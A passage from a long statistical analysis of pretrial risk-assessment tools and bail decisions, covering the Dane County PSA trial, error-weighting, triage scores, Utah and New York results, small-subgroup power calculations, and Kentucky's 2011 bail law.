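The cases with a printout narrow these bounds. Say the recommendation is a signature bond for 65 of every 100 people. Without the printout, the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of the 65, and 11 offend. The other 10 are the people whose conduct is unknown, so between 11 and 21 of the 65 would offend on a signature bond. With the printout, the judge gives signature bonds to 58 of the 65, and 13 offend, so the number is between 13 and 20. Random assignment makes the two groups of 65 alike, so the narrower range applies to both. Therefore k is between 2 and 9, and following the recommendation would add between 4 and 18 errors.

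In the Dane County cases without the printout, the DMF recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the commissioner set it for 25%. He gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the DMF recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended signature bonds. For new crime, the researchers found that always following the DMF would have produced significantly more false positives than the commissioner's decisions, both overall and among non-white and male defendants. The total error rate for non-white defendants would also have been significantly higher. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant, and neither were the results for white or female defendants.

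The small number of women may explain why the researchers found nothing significant for them, but a small sample does not explain the result for white defendants, who outnumber non-white defendants in the data. The paper doesn't test whether the effect differs by race, but it plausibly could. MDRC found that judges made decisions milder than the DMF recommended more often for Black defendants. Always following the DMF would remove those milder decisions, and if many of the people who received them were harmless, false positives would rise most among Black defendants.

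The paper calls this system "PSA-alone", although the recommendation comes from the county's own rule, the DMF. A county could keep the PSA scores but recommend cash bail only at a score of 6. That would produce fewer false positives and probably more false negatives. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Dane County's rule than against the PSA.

### How bad is each error?

A total error rate treats unnecessary cash bail and a new crime as equally bad. The framework also allows other weights. Let c be the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. The cost of a set of decisions is then

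false negatives + c × false positives.

In the invented example, the loss from following the recommendation exceeds the loss from leaving the decision to the judge by (k − 5) + c(5 + k). If k is 2, the value most favorable to the recommendation, the difference is 7c − 3, so the judge is certain to be better if c is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If k is 9, the difference is 14c + 4, which is positive for any c, so these data could never prove that the recommendation is better.

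The Dane County results have the same pattern. For new crime, the commissioner without the printout did significantly better than the DMF when c was at least 1.78. The preprint gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, the comparison was inconclusive. The DMF was not significantly better at any value of c the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The results for non-white and male defendants were similar. For white and female defendants, the comparison for new crime was inconclusive at every value of c.

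According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the score gives worse results. The abstract doesn't qualify this claim, but for new crime, the overall data support it only if one considers unnecessary cash bail nearly twice as bad as a new crime. Someone might reasonably hold that view when the bail means weeks in jail and the crime is a petty theft, but many people would not.

The threshold for violent crime is lower because violent crime is rare. About 95% of defendants had none on record, so almost every additional cash bail would be a false positive. Even with the lower threshold of 0.35, the commissioner is significantly better only if a violent crime is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Someone who considers it ten times as bad can't tell from these data which system is better.

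### Llama 3 in place of the judge

The same method can test any system that produces a recommendation for each defendant, including systems that no court has used. The researchers tried Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it each defendant's PSA inputs and told it to act as a judge in Dane County. They instructed it to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and cash bail if the risk of a missed court date or a new crime was too high.

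Llama 3 set cash bail more often than the commissioner. It produced substantially more false positives overall and in every race and gender group, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The preprint also reports a higher total error rate for Llama 3.

The model tested is now old, and it had little information. The commissioner also had a police affidavit and heard from the lawyers. The prompt didn't include how often people offend or a definition of "too high", so different wording might have produced milder decisions. The result is weak evidence of what current models could do with the full case file.

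### When cash bail changes nothing

The framework counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended under cash bail. Its developers acknowledge this limitation. For example, two defendants, Ann and Beth, might each have a 50% chance of committing a new crime on a signature bond. Cash bail would lower Ann's chance to 10% but Beth's only to 45%. They would get the same risk score, although the case for setting cash bail is much stronger for Ann.

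*Triage Score*, which Imai, Shin, Greiner and Halen released in June 2026, proposes taking both possibilities into account. The name comes from medicine, where modern triage gives priority to the patients who would benefit most from treatment. The paper explains how to assign a value to each decision for each principal stratum and how to compare ways of deciding, but it does not build a score for courts to use.

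The next table shows the net benefit of setting cash bail. A new crime on a signature bond is a loss of 1, and cash bail is a loss of 0.2. The triage column also includes a loss of 1 for a new crime under cash bail, which the risk score column leaves out.

| Stratum | Benefit under a risk score | Benefit under a triage score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Preventable | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Risky | +0.8 | −0.2 |
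| Backlash | −0.2 | −1.2 |

If cash bail never causes crime, Ann has a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of being preventable and a 10% chance of being risky. Beth's chances are 50%, 5% and 45%. Under the risk score values, cash bail has an expected benefit of 0.3 for both women. Under the triage values, the expected benefit is 0.2 for Ann and −0.15 for Beth, so the judge should set cash bail only for Ann.

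Cash bail may work better for Ann because she can't pay it and being in jail keeps her from committing a crime, while Beth pays and goes home. In that case, a triage score that assigns bail the same cost for everyone would recommend cash bail for the poorer woman because she can't afford it. Since Black and Latino defendants are less likely to be able to pay, such a score could widen racial gaps even if the groups were equally likely to offend on a signature bond. The method lets the costs vary with a defendant's characteristics, so a court could assign a higher cost to bail that would keep someone in jail. The Utah analysis does not do this.

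The researchers also add a penalty for regret, which applies when another decision would have turned out well. To keep the total penalty measurable, they require each part of it to depend on only one potential outcome. As a result, a judge who releases a safe person can still incur a small regret penalty, because the person would also have committed no crime under cash bail.

An advantage of the requirement is that the subtraction used for false positives also works for people who would offend under cash bail, because randomization makes their number equal in both halves of a trial. When only two decisions are possible, comparing a judge with and without advice therefore needs no assumption about what the judge knew.

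If new crimes count equally under both decisions and there is no regret penalty, the comparison only requires counting all new crimes and all cash bail orders. This is close to the simple comparison the statistician Philip Dawid considered sufficient. Choosing the best decision for a particular defendant still requires estimating how that person would respond to each decision.

### Results from Utah

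The researchers applied these ideas to 9,855 cases from the trial in four Utah counties. Because there was no hearing, defendants could not know whether the judge had seen the PSA. The researchers obtained all the materials the judges used, including the police affidavits, and used a language model to convert the affidavits' text into numbers for their statistical adjustments. This addresses the objection that the Dane County data left out things the commissioner knew.

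The table shows results calculated from the paper's published percentages. "Released" means the judge did not require cash bail. The researchers tracked new crime for two years.

| | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Released, new crime (false negatives) | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Released, no new crime | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| New crime, all defendants | 16% | 17% |

The PSA reduced false positives by about 4.5 percentage points and increased false negatives by about 0.8, as estimated by the subtraction method. Chance would not easily explain either change, but it could easily explain the rise in new crime among all defendants. Someone who considers an unnecessary cash bail at least a fifth as bad as a false negative should conclude that the PSA improved these decisions.

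The effect on decisions was much clearer than in Dane County, probably because Utah judges were far stricter than the recommendations. The PSA recommended release in about two thirds of cases, while judges without it released fewer than one person in five. The advice could therefore move many decisions toward release, whereas in Dane County it moved decisions in both directions.

The paper focuses on how its conclusion about the PSA depends on the weight given to each harm. Giving more weight to the harm of cash bail makes the PSA look better, because judges who see it set cash bail less often. Counting outcomes under cash bail can make the comparison less certain, because the result then depends on how many people respond to bail. It also changes which decision rule is best. In one analysis of missed court dates, counting those that happen despite cash bail led to a rule that used cash bail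 substantially less.

The paper reports no results by gender or race. This is a missed opportunity, because about 2,500 of the defendants (a quarter) were women, six times as many as in the first-year Dane County data, and 55% of all defendants were non-white. Gender and race were also among the variables available for choosing the best rules, and a court that adopted a rule based on either could face a legal challenge. According to slides Imai presented on *Triage Score* in January 2026, the team was planning a randomized trial of a triage score.

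### Unwarranted disparity in New York City

The subtraction method measures how advice changes a judge's errors, but not whether the judge already made more errors for one group. Measuring that requires knowing how many people in each group are harmless. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated that number for New York City in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

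Researchers can estimate the share of a whole group that would offend if released by comparing judges who receive similar cases but release different shares of them. Suppose one judge releases 60% of group A, and 10% of those released offend. Another judge releases 80%, and 15% of those released offend. If the pattern continues in a straight line, 20% would offend under a judge who released everyone. The same calculation for group B might give 40%.

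The researchers can then calculate how any judge treats people who would behave alike if released. The next table shows this for the judge who releases 80% of group A, with 100 people in each group.

| Released by the judge | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not offend if released | 68 of 80 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 5 points |
| Would offend if released | 12 of 20 (60%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 5 points |
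| Everyone | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The unwarranted disparity is the average of the gaps in the first two rows, weighted by each row's share of all defendants. Here it is 5 points, so half of the 10-point gap in release rates remains among people who would behave alike. The other half arises because more people in group B would offend if released.

In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unwarranted disparity. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk. Their measure covers disparity from any source, including apparently neutral criteria that disadvantage one group.

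| Measure | People compared | What it requires | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal fairness | Those who would behave alike under every decision | Randomized advice and assumptions about bail's effects and the judge's information | The gap with and without advice |
| Change in errors | Those who would behave alike on a signature bond | Randomized advice that affects conduct only through the bail decision | Only the change that advice causes |
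| Unwarranted disparity | Those who would behave alike if released | Nearly random assignment of judges and an extrapolation | The existing gap |

Like the count of errors, unwarranted disparity does not account for whether detention would prevent the crime. It also depends on the extrapolation, which is less reliable if no judge releases almost everyone. The preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* contrasts such studies with a randomized trial, whose design can guarantee the necessary assumptions.

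The New York figure concerns race, not gender, and describes judges' decisions rather than the effect of showing them a score. A court with many judges could measure that effect by randomizing which cases come with a score, then estimating the unwarranted disparity separately for cases with and without one. Dane County's data can't support this estimate because one commissioner heard most of the cases.

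## Women of particular races: what a small subgroup can and cannot show

None of the Dane County studies gives separate results for women of each race. Imai and colleagues estimated the printout's effects for women as a whole but compared races only among men, because just 400 of the 1,891 people were women. Their table of raw counts does divide the women by race. Non-white women received signature bonds in 92% of cases with the printout and 79% without it, while the rate for white women was 79% either way. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect on non-white women. The counts are also interim, covering half of the trial's cases and half of the planned follow-up, according to the guide to the data on R-universe. Calculations from them illustrate what a small group can show and are not findings about the PSA.

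### The counts for four groups

| Signature bonds | Without printout | With printout | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 64 of 81 (79%) | 67 of 73 (92%) | +13 points | ±11 |
| White women | 91 of 115 (79%) | 104 of 131 (79%) | 0 points | ±10 |
| Non-white men | 261 of 366 (71%) | 258 of 368 (70%) | −1 point | ±7 |
| White men | 289 of 381 (76%) | 276 of 376 (73%) | −2 points | ±6 |

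Women as a whole received signature bonds about 5 points more often with the printout, and almost all of that rise comes from the 154 non-white women. The gap between white and non-white defendants narrowed by nearly 3 points with the printout, but by only about 1 point among men alone.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The printout may have helped non-white women and done nothing for white women. Or it may have had the same modest effect, or no effect, on all women, and chance made the effect look large in one group and absent in the other.

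### Testing the 13-point difference

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the effect on non-white women it is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 81 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 73) ≈ 5.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 24 points, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It excludes zero, so a researcher who looked only at this row would call the effect statistically significant.

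An exact test supports the same conclusion. Greiner and colleagues relied mainly on permutation tests, which reshuffle the cases to see what chance alone would produce. Of the 154 non-white women, 23 received cash bail, 17 of the 81 without the printout and 6 of the 73 with it. If the printout made no difference, the same 23 women would have received cash bail either way, and only their case numbers determined how many of them had a printout. Across all the ways of dividing the 154 women into groups of 81 and 73, a split at least as unlikely as 17 to 6 occurs 4% of the time. This p-value is below the usual threshold of 5%.

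But a p-value of 0.04 has its usual meaning only if the test of non-white women was planned in advance. Here they attract attention because their effect is the largest of the four groups. If the printout affected nobody, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one of the four groups would have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. That gives 0.16, which is not significant.

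Even this correction is lenient, because a reader looking for effects would also have checked missed court dates, new crime and violent crime. Four groups and four measures make 16 tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56%. Imai and colleagues also divided the defendants into five age groups and found suggestive effects among people aged 29 to 35. Making many comparisons often produces effects like this, confined to a narrow age band in the middle of the range.

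Extra measures can also give false reassurance. Six non-white women had bail over $1,000 without the printout and none did with it, which gives a p-value of 0.03. These six women are among the 17 already counted, so the result is not independent confirmation.

The claim that the printout helped non-white women *more than white women* requires an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly instead of checking which of them is significant. The effects differ by 12.8 − 0.3 = 12.5 points, with a standard error of √(5.6² + 5.2²) ≈ 7.6 points. The confidence interval runs from −2 to 27 points, and the p-value is 0.10, or 0.07 if the test compares odds instead of percentages. The data are therefore compatible with the same effect on both groups of women, even before any correction for having chosen the comparison after seeing the counts.

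Some people would ask instead whether being a non-white woman matters beyond the separate effects of race and gender. If those effects just added together, the effect on non-white women would equal the effect on white women plus the difference between the effects on non-white and white men, or 0.3 + (−1.2 + 2.4) = 1.5 points. The observed effect is about 11 points higher than that, but the margin of error on this comparison is 17 points because it combines the chance errors of all four groups.

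The commissioner's response to the scores is another reason to doubt the 13-point effect for non-white women. Across all first-year hearings, the printout increased signature bonds most at a new-crime score of 3, by about 8 points. If the commissioner responded to the scores the same way for everyone, a group made up entirely of people with that score would have gained only about 8 points. An effect of 13 points would mean that he responded differently to non-white women, or that something else on the printout mattered more for them. Both are possible, but it is at least as likely that chance inflated a smaller effect.

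### How large an effect the trial could detect

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when the true effect is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest true effect that meets this target is about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84 so that the estimate exceeds that threshold 80% of the time.

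With 154 people divided equally and a 79% rate of signature bonds without advice, that is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.79 × 0.21 / 77) ≈ 18 points.

The formula is slightly rough, because chance variation shrinks as a rate approaches 100%. A more careful calculation puts the smallest reliably detectable change at about 16 points for an increase and 21 for a decrease. The rate could have risen by at most 21 points, to 100%. An increase would therefore have been reliably detectable only if the printout had spared at least three quarters of the non-white women who would otherwise have received cash bail.

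Smaller effects would matter to the people affected, but detecting them requires far more data. The table uses the same formula and assumes that non-white women remain 8% of cases.

| True effect | Non-white women needed | Total cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 160 | 2,000 |
| 10 points | 520 | 6,400 |
| 5 points | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| 3 points | 5,800 | 71,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. At the first year's pace, 26,000 cases would take Dane County almost 14 years.

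Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true effect on non-white women were 5 points, a trial with 154 of them would find a significant effect only about one time in eight. This would happen only when chance pushed the estimate to 12 points or more, at least twice the true effect. A much smaller effect, inflated by chance, could therefore produce an estimate close to the 13 points in the Dane County data.

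The same problem explains why an effect that is clear in the whole sample can be hard to detect in a subgroup. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the printout raised the commissioner's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Non-white women are about a twelfth of the sample, so their standard error would be about √12 (3.5) times as large, or 7 points. An effect of 5.6 points on them would be smaller than its standard error.

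Interaction tests need even more data. If a trial has two groups of equal size, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. Among the women in the interim data, the test could reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points between the two effects.

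The full trial can detect somewhat smaller effects. The interim data cover 40% to 50% of its cases, depending on how the cases are counted, so the full trial probably included 310 to 390 non-white women. That would be enough to detect an effect of 12 or 13 points, about the size of the interim difference. If the true effect was half as large, the trial would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the PSA did no harm is therefore weak evidence about non-white women in particular.

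### Why violent crime is harder to study

About one in five non-white women received cash bail when the judge had no printout, so there are a reasonable number of bail cases to compare. New violent crime is much rarer, occurring in only about 3% of women's cases in the interim report. Imai and colleagues do not divide the outcomes by both gender and race, but at that rate, about 5 of the 154 non-white women would have been arrested for a new violent crime.

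Five cases are too few for a useful comparison. If the printout had no effect, all five would still fall in the same half of the trial about 6% of the time, so even the most lopsided result would be only borderline evidence of an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 3% to 6%, a trial would need about 1,500 non-white women, or more than 18,000 cases in total. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5% would take about twice as many.

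Small numbers of events can also produce confidence intervals that look precise. Among women without the violence flag, Greiner and colleagues estimated that the printout raised violent crime by 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.6. They dismissed this result because it came from 10 arrests, and a different bail decision or a chance encounter for two or three women could have changed it.

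The interim data also omit arrests in other Wisconsin counties that never led to charges. If such omissions are equally common with and without the printout, they don't create a false effect, but they leave fewer events with which to detect a real one. Following everyone for two years, as the researchers planned for their final analysis, would add events. But an arrest long after the case ends is less likely to depend on the original bail decision, so the extra events may dilute the effect.

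### What the "non-white" category hides

Merging races makes the groups larger, but the results then describe the merged group rather than each race in it. Dane County's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) reports that the people in custody whom the county assessed in roughly the trial's first year were 53.3% white, 43.8% Black, 1.5% Asian and 0.6% Native American. Black people were thus about 94% of everyone not recorded as white.

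If the same proportions held among women, the 154 non-white women included about 144 Black women, 5 Asian women, 2 Native American women and a few others. A result for "non-white women" would then be almost entirely a result for Black women. If the printout reduced signature bonds by 50 points for the ten or so women who were not Black, the average for all non-white women would fall by only about 3 points, far too little to notice.

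Because of the merger, the studies also compare different groups. Greiner and colleagues compared only Black and white defendants and left out the 67 hearings in their "Other" category, while Imai and colleagues put everyone who was not white in one group. The numbers are close enough that this hardly matters in Dane County, but the non-white group would be very different in a place with many Hispanic, Asian or Native American defendants.

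Neither analysis gives results for Hispanic defendants. The trial's data list ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic woman recorded as white would be counted in the white group. Separating each group would be more informative in principle, but five Asian women are too few to estimate an effect. A report could list the counts for each group and leave the effects blank.

### When "no significant difference" looks like equal treatment

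Without the printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 79% of non-white women and 79% of white women. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the matching rates do not establish that he treated the two groups equally. Across many similar cases, he might have favored either group by up to about 12 points.

The same applies to the printout's apparent lack of effect on white women. The estimate is almost exactly zero, but the confidence interval runs from −10 to +10 points. An effect of 10 points in either direction would mean that the printout changed the kind of bail for one white woman in ten. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, even when it is false.

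Showing that two groups fare equally requires an equivalence test, which assumes that they differ by more than a tolerable amount until the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be tolerable, for example 5 points, and concludes that the groups fare equally only if the entire confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. A trial with Dane County's mix of defendants would need roughly 20,000 cases to show in this way that the printout affects non-white and white women alike, even if the estimated difference were exactly zero.

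Even with unlimited data, equal rates would not rule out a difference among women with similar records. Checking for one means dividing an already small group further.

### Getting more from small groups

A researcher who writes down a single prediction before seeing the data can test it at the usual significance threshold, without correcting for multiple tests. This works only if the prediction is specific and the researcher reports the result whatever it is.

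The interim pattern could serve as such a prediction for the rest of the Dane County trial. Researchers would test whether the printout increased signature bonds for non-white women, using only cases from after the first year. These probably include 150 to 230 non-white women. If the true effect is 13 points, the test would have a one-half to two-thirds chance of confirming it. If the effect is 5 points, the test would probably not confirm it, and the question would remain open.

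**Adjusting for criminal records** can make the estimate more precise without adding people. Randomization balanced the whole sample well, but in a group of 154, one half can easily end up with longer records than the other. The public data contain each person's charges, convictions and missed court dates, along with a variable that combines gender and race. If these records explain a fifth of the variation in bail decisions, adjusting for them improves precision about as much as adding a quarter more women. The researcher should choose the adjustment before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward would be another way to search for a significant result.

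**Partial pooling** uses the other groups to correct an extreme estimate. It moves each group's result towards the average of all the groups, and moves it furthest when the group is small. The method assumes that the true effects in different groups vary around a common average, with a standard deviation τ. The weight on a group's own result is then

τ² / (τ² + standard error²),

and the rest of the weight goes to the common average. Suppose that τ is 4 points, which is roughly what the four effects suggest after allowing for chance. The weight for non-white women is 16 / (16 + 31) = 0.34. With a common average of 1.2 points, the pooled estimate is 0.34 × 12.8 + 0.66 × 1.2 ≈ 5 points.

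| | Raw effect | Weight on own result | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | +12.8 points | 0.34 | +5.1 points |
| White women | +0.3 points | 0.37 | +0.8 points |
| Non-white men | −1.2 points | 0.59 | −0.2 points |
| White men | −2.4 points | 0.62 | −1.1 points |

The pooled estimate for non-white women has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is compatible with no effect. It is a better guess than 13 points if there was no prior reason to expect non-white women to differ more from the average than any other group. If the printout did affect them unusually, pooling would hide most of that effect. The pooled estimate also depends heavily on τ, and four groups are too few to estimate τ well. The estimate is 2 points if τ is 2 points, and 10 points if τ is 10.

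Machine learning can be used to find the people whom advice affects most, without a researcher naming the groups. An algorithm can combine age, charges, record, gender and race into thousands of groups, which makes false discoveries almost certain unless the analysis guards against them. If the printout had no effect and someone compared 100 separate groups of 154 people, the largest apparent increase in signature bonds would typically be around 16 percentage points.

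The usual safeguard is to split the data. The researcher trains the algorithm on one half to predict the printout's effect from people's characteristics, then uses it to select a group from the other half, such as the fifth of people with the largest predicted effects. Within that group, the researcher compares those who had the printout with those who didn't. Because the second half wasn't used to train the algorithm, an ordinary confidence interval is valid even if the algorithm predicts badly. Researchers can also swap the halves and combine the results, as long as the margin of error accounts for using the data twice.

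A valid estimate can still be imprecise. A fifth of one half of the interim data is about 190 people, and the margin of error on the effect among them would be around 12 points. The group might also be hard to describe, such as people under 30 with a pending charge and no missed court dates. This kind of search can help a court decide whose cases most need a second look, but someone who wants to know how the printout affects Black women would do better to test that directly.

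**Studying more people from the subgroup** is the only remedy that adds information about the subgroup itself. Researchers can choose to run a study where more non-white women are arrested. The largest county in the six-group test of the PSA released 4,384 Black women in 2017 and 2018, about twice as many as a trial would need to detect a 5-point effect from Dane County's starting rate. Researchers could also oversample women by continuing to randomize their cases after enough men have been enrolled. The later cases are comparable with the earlier ones only if the court's practices haven't changed, and a court may be reluctant to run an experiment on people selected by gender or race.

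Combining trials is usually more practical. With 1,400 non-white women from several sites, about nine times as many as in the interim data, researchers could detect an effect of about 6 points if the starting rate matched Dane County's. They would combine the results by weighting each site's estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. For example, if a small trial finds an effect of 13 points with a standard error of 6, and a larger one finds 3 points with a standard error of 2, the combined estimate is 4 points with a standard error of 1.9. This calculation assumes that the true effect is the same at both sites. Courts have different laws, recommendation rules and starting rates, so a better model lets the true effect vary between sites, just as partial pooling lets it vary between groups. The sites must also record race in compatible ways.

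## Pretrial scores introduced without a trial: Kentucky and Travis County, Texas

Most courts that adopted risk scores did so for everyone at once, without a randomized trial. To estimate the effects, researchers compare decisions before and after the change, or people on either side of a cutoff. They have done this for Kentucky, where a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, and for Travis County, Texas, which adopted a score overnight in 2013. In Kentucky, white defendants gained about twice as much from the recommendation as Black defendants. Most of this difference seems to have arisen because judges in mostly white counties followed the recommendation more often, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. In Travis County, judges released more people without requiring money, but the increase lasted only about two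 months. The research in both places provides little evidence about gender.

### An algorithm in place of the judge

The best-known estimate of what an algorithm could achieve came after both reforms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated replacing New York City judges' release decisions with an algorithm's. They found that the jail population could have fallen by 42% with no change in crime, as Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. They also found that the algorithm could achieve such gains without widening racial gaps.

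The gain comes from choosing more carefully whom to jail. If judges jail 100 people, many of whom would have caused no trouble, jailing 58 better-chosen people could prevent as many offenses. But because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to infer how the people in jail would have behaved. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons missing from the records, the true gain would be smaller.

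A simulation that replaces judges with an algorithm does not show what happens when judges receive advice from one. Albright distinguishes four arrangements: a judge with no algorithm, a judge who sees a prediction, a judge who also sees a recommendation, and a rule that decides the case. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the first with the last, but most courts use one of the middle two, where the effect also depends on which recommendations judges reject.

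Judges may have reasons to reject many of the algorithm's recommendations. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if the judge releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A judge who worries about blame may therefore keep jailing people whom an algorithm would release. Racial gaps are equally hard to predict. A designer who controls every decision can choose cutoffs that keep a gap from widening, but when judges can overrule the algorithm, the gap also depends on which defendants' recommendations they reject.

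### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky had used pretrial scores since 1976, but judges did not have to consider them. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required judges to consider the risk level when making bail decisions. It also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for everyone rated low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people rated high risk.

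Judges made these decisions by telephone. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the person and the alleged incident. The judge set bail within a few minutes. To reject the new recommendation, the judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

The score itself was a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. McKay lists them all:

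| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Missed court in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified, sufficient means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
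| Missed court for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer told the judge the level but not the number. Gender and race added no points, but being poor could. Suppose someone has a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse. That makes 13 points, so the person is a moderate risk and gets the lenient recommendation. If the officer also can't verify that the person has enough to live on, the total rises to 14, and the person is a high risk and no longer gets that recommendation.

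The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. It was for lenient bail in the low and moderate categories, which included about 90% of cases, while judges had been granting lenient bail in 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have applied only to scores below 4.

### A small increase in releases

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the law's effects with an event study, which tracks an outcome over time to detect a break when the policy changes. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the effect on release was small. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overruling the recommendation for about two thirds of them.

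A large effect on bail can produce only a small effect on release. Albright estimates that lenient bail increased by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases, but many of those who benefited may have been able to pay their bail anyway. If 15 of every 100 people no longer need money to go home, and 10 of them would have found it, only 5 more people are released. The other 10 still benefit because they keep their money.

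Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased. The effects on bail and release then faded as judges returned to their old habits, a pattern that The Intercept (2020) also described. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) quotes a Kentucky judge who found it hard to defer to "this mathematical model that I don't really understand all that well".

An event study can confuse the effects of changes made at the same time, and House Bill 463 made many in its roughly 150 pages. For example, it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Suppose that before the law, police arrest 30 people for minor offenses and 70 for more serious ones, and judges release 27 of the first group and 42 of the second, or 69% overall. After the law, the 30 people with minor offenses get citations and never reach a judge. If judges now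 release 46 of the other 70, up from 42, the overall release rate falls to 66% even though judges have become more lenient. Missed court dates could also appear to rise because the people still being arrested are riskier. Adjusting for charges and criminal records reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### The effect of the recommendation itself

Stevenson studied the effect of the law as a whole, whereas Albright's 2025 paper tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky is a good place for this because judges already had access to risk levels before the law. In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner received the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so the trial can't separate their effects.

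Albright mainly uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, and subtracts the change among high-risk cases, which did not. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, the rate for high-risk cases should have risen too. It hardly moved, while the rate for the other cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The method fails if something other than the recommendation affected only the lower-risk cases. Because the switch to citations might have done this, Albright removed the offenses it covered, leaving about 131,000 cases.

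A second comparison uses the cutoff between moderate and high risk. People with 13 and 14 points have similar records, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it. Part of this gap has other causes, because people above the cutoff were also labeled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. Before the law, when these two differences already existed but the recommendation did not, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2. Since only 16% of people with 14 points got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

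Part of the 6.2 points could come from the label rather than the recommendation, because some judges may not have heard the risk levels until the law required it. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label "low" increased lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they had heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

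These estimates rely on a short comparison period. Kentucky changed its scoring formula in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable scores from before the law. The recommendation also affected people whose low risk could hardly have surprised a judge. Among people arrested for a misdemeanor with a score of 0, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

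Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released person committed a crime. The results fit this theory, but they also fit simpler ones. The law required a reason for every override, and some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving one, or because they felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. A recommendation from a county's own rule, like the DMF in Dane County, might influence judges less.

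### Unequal counties or unequal treatment

Even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, a recommendation can create a statewide racial gap. In an invented example, a state has a rural county, where most defendants are white, and a city, where most are Black. Three quarters of the state's white defendants live in the rural county, and three quarters of its Black defendants in the city. Before the recommendation, 30% of all defendants get lenient bail.

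| Lenient bail after the recommendation | If counties respond differently | If judges treat races differently |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, rural county | 50% | 46% |
| Black defendants, rural county | 50% | 38% |
| White defendants, city | 34% | 46% |
| Black defendants, city | 34% | 38% |
| All white defendants | 46% | 46% |
| All Black defendants | 38% | 38% |

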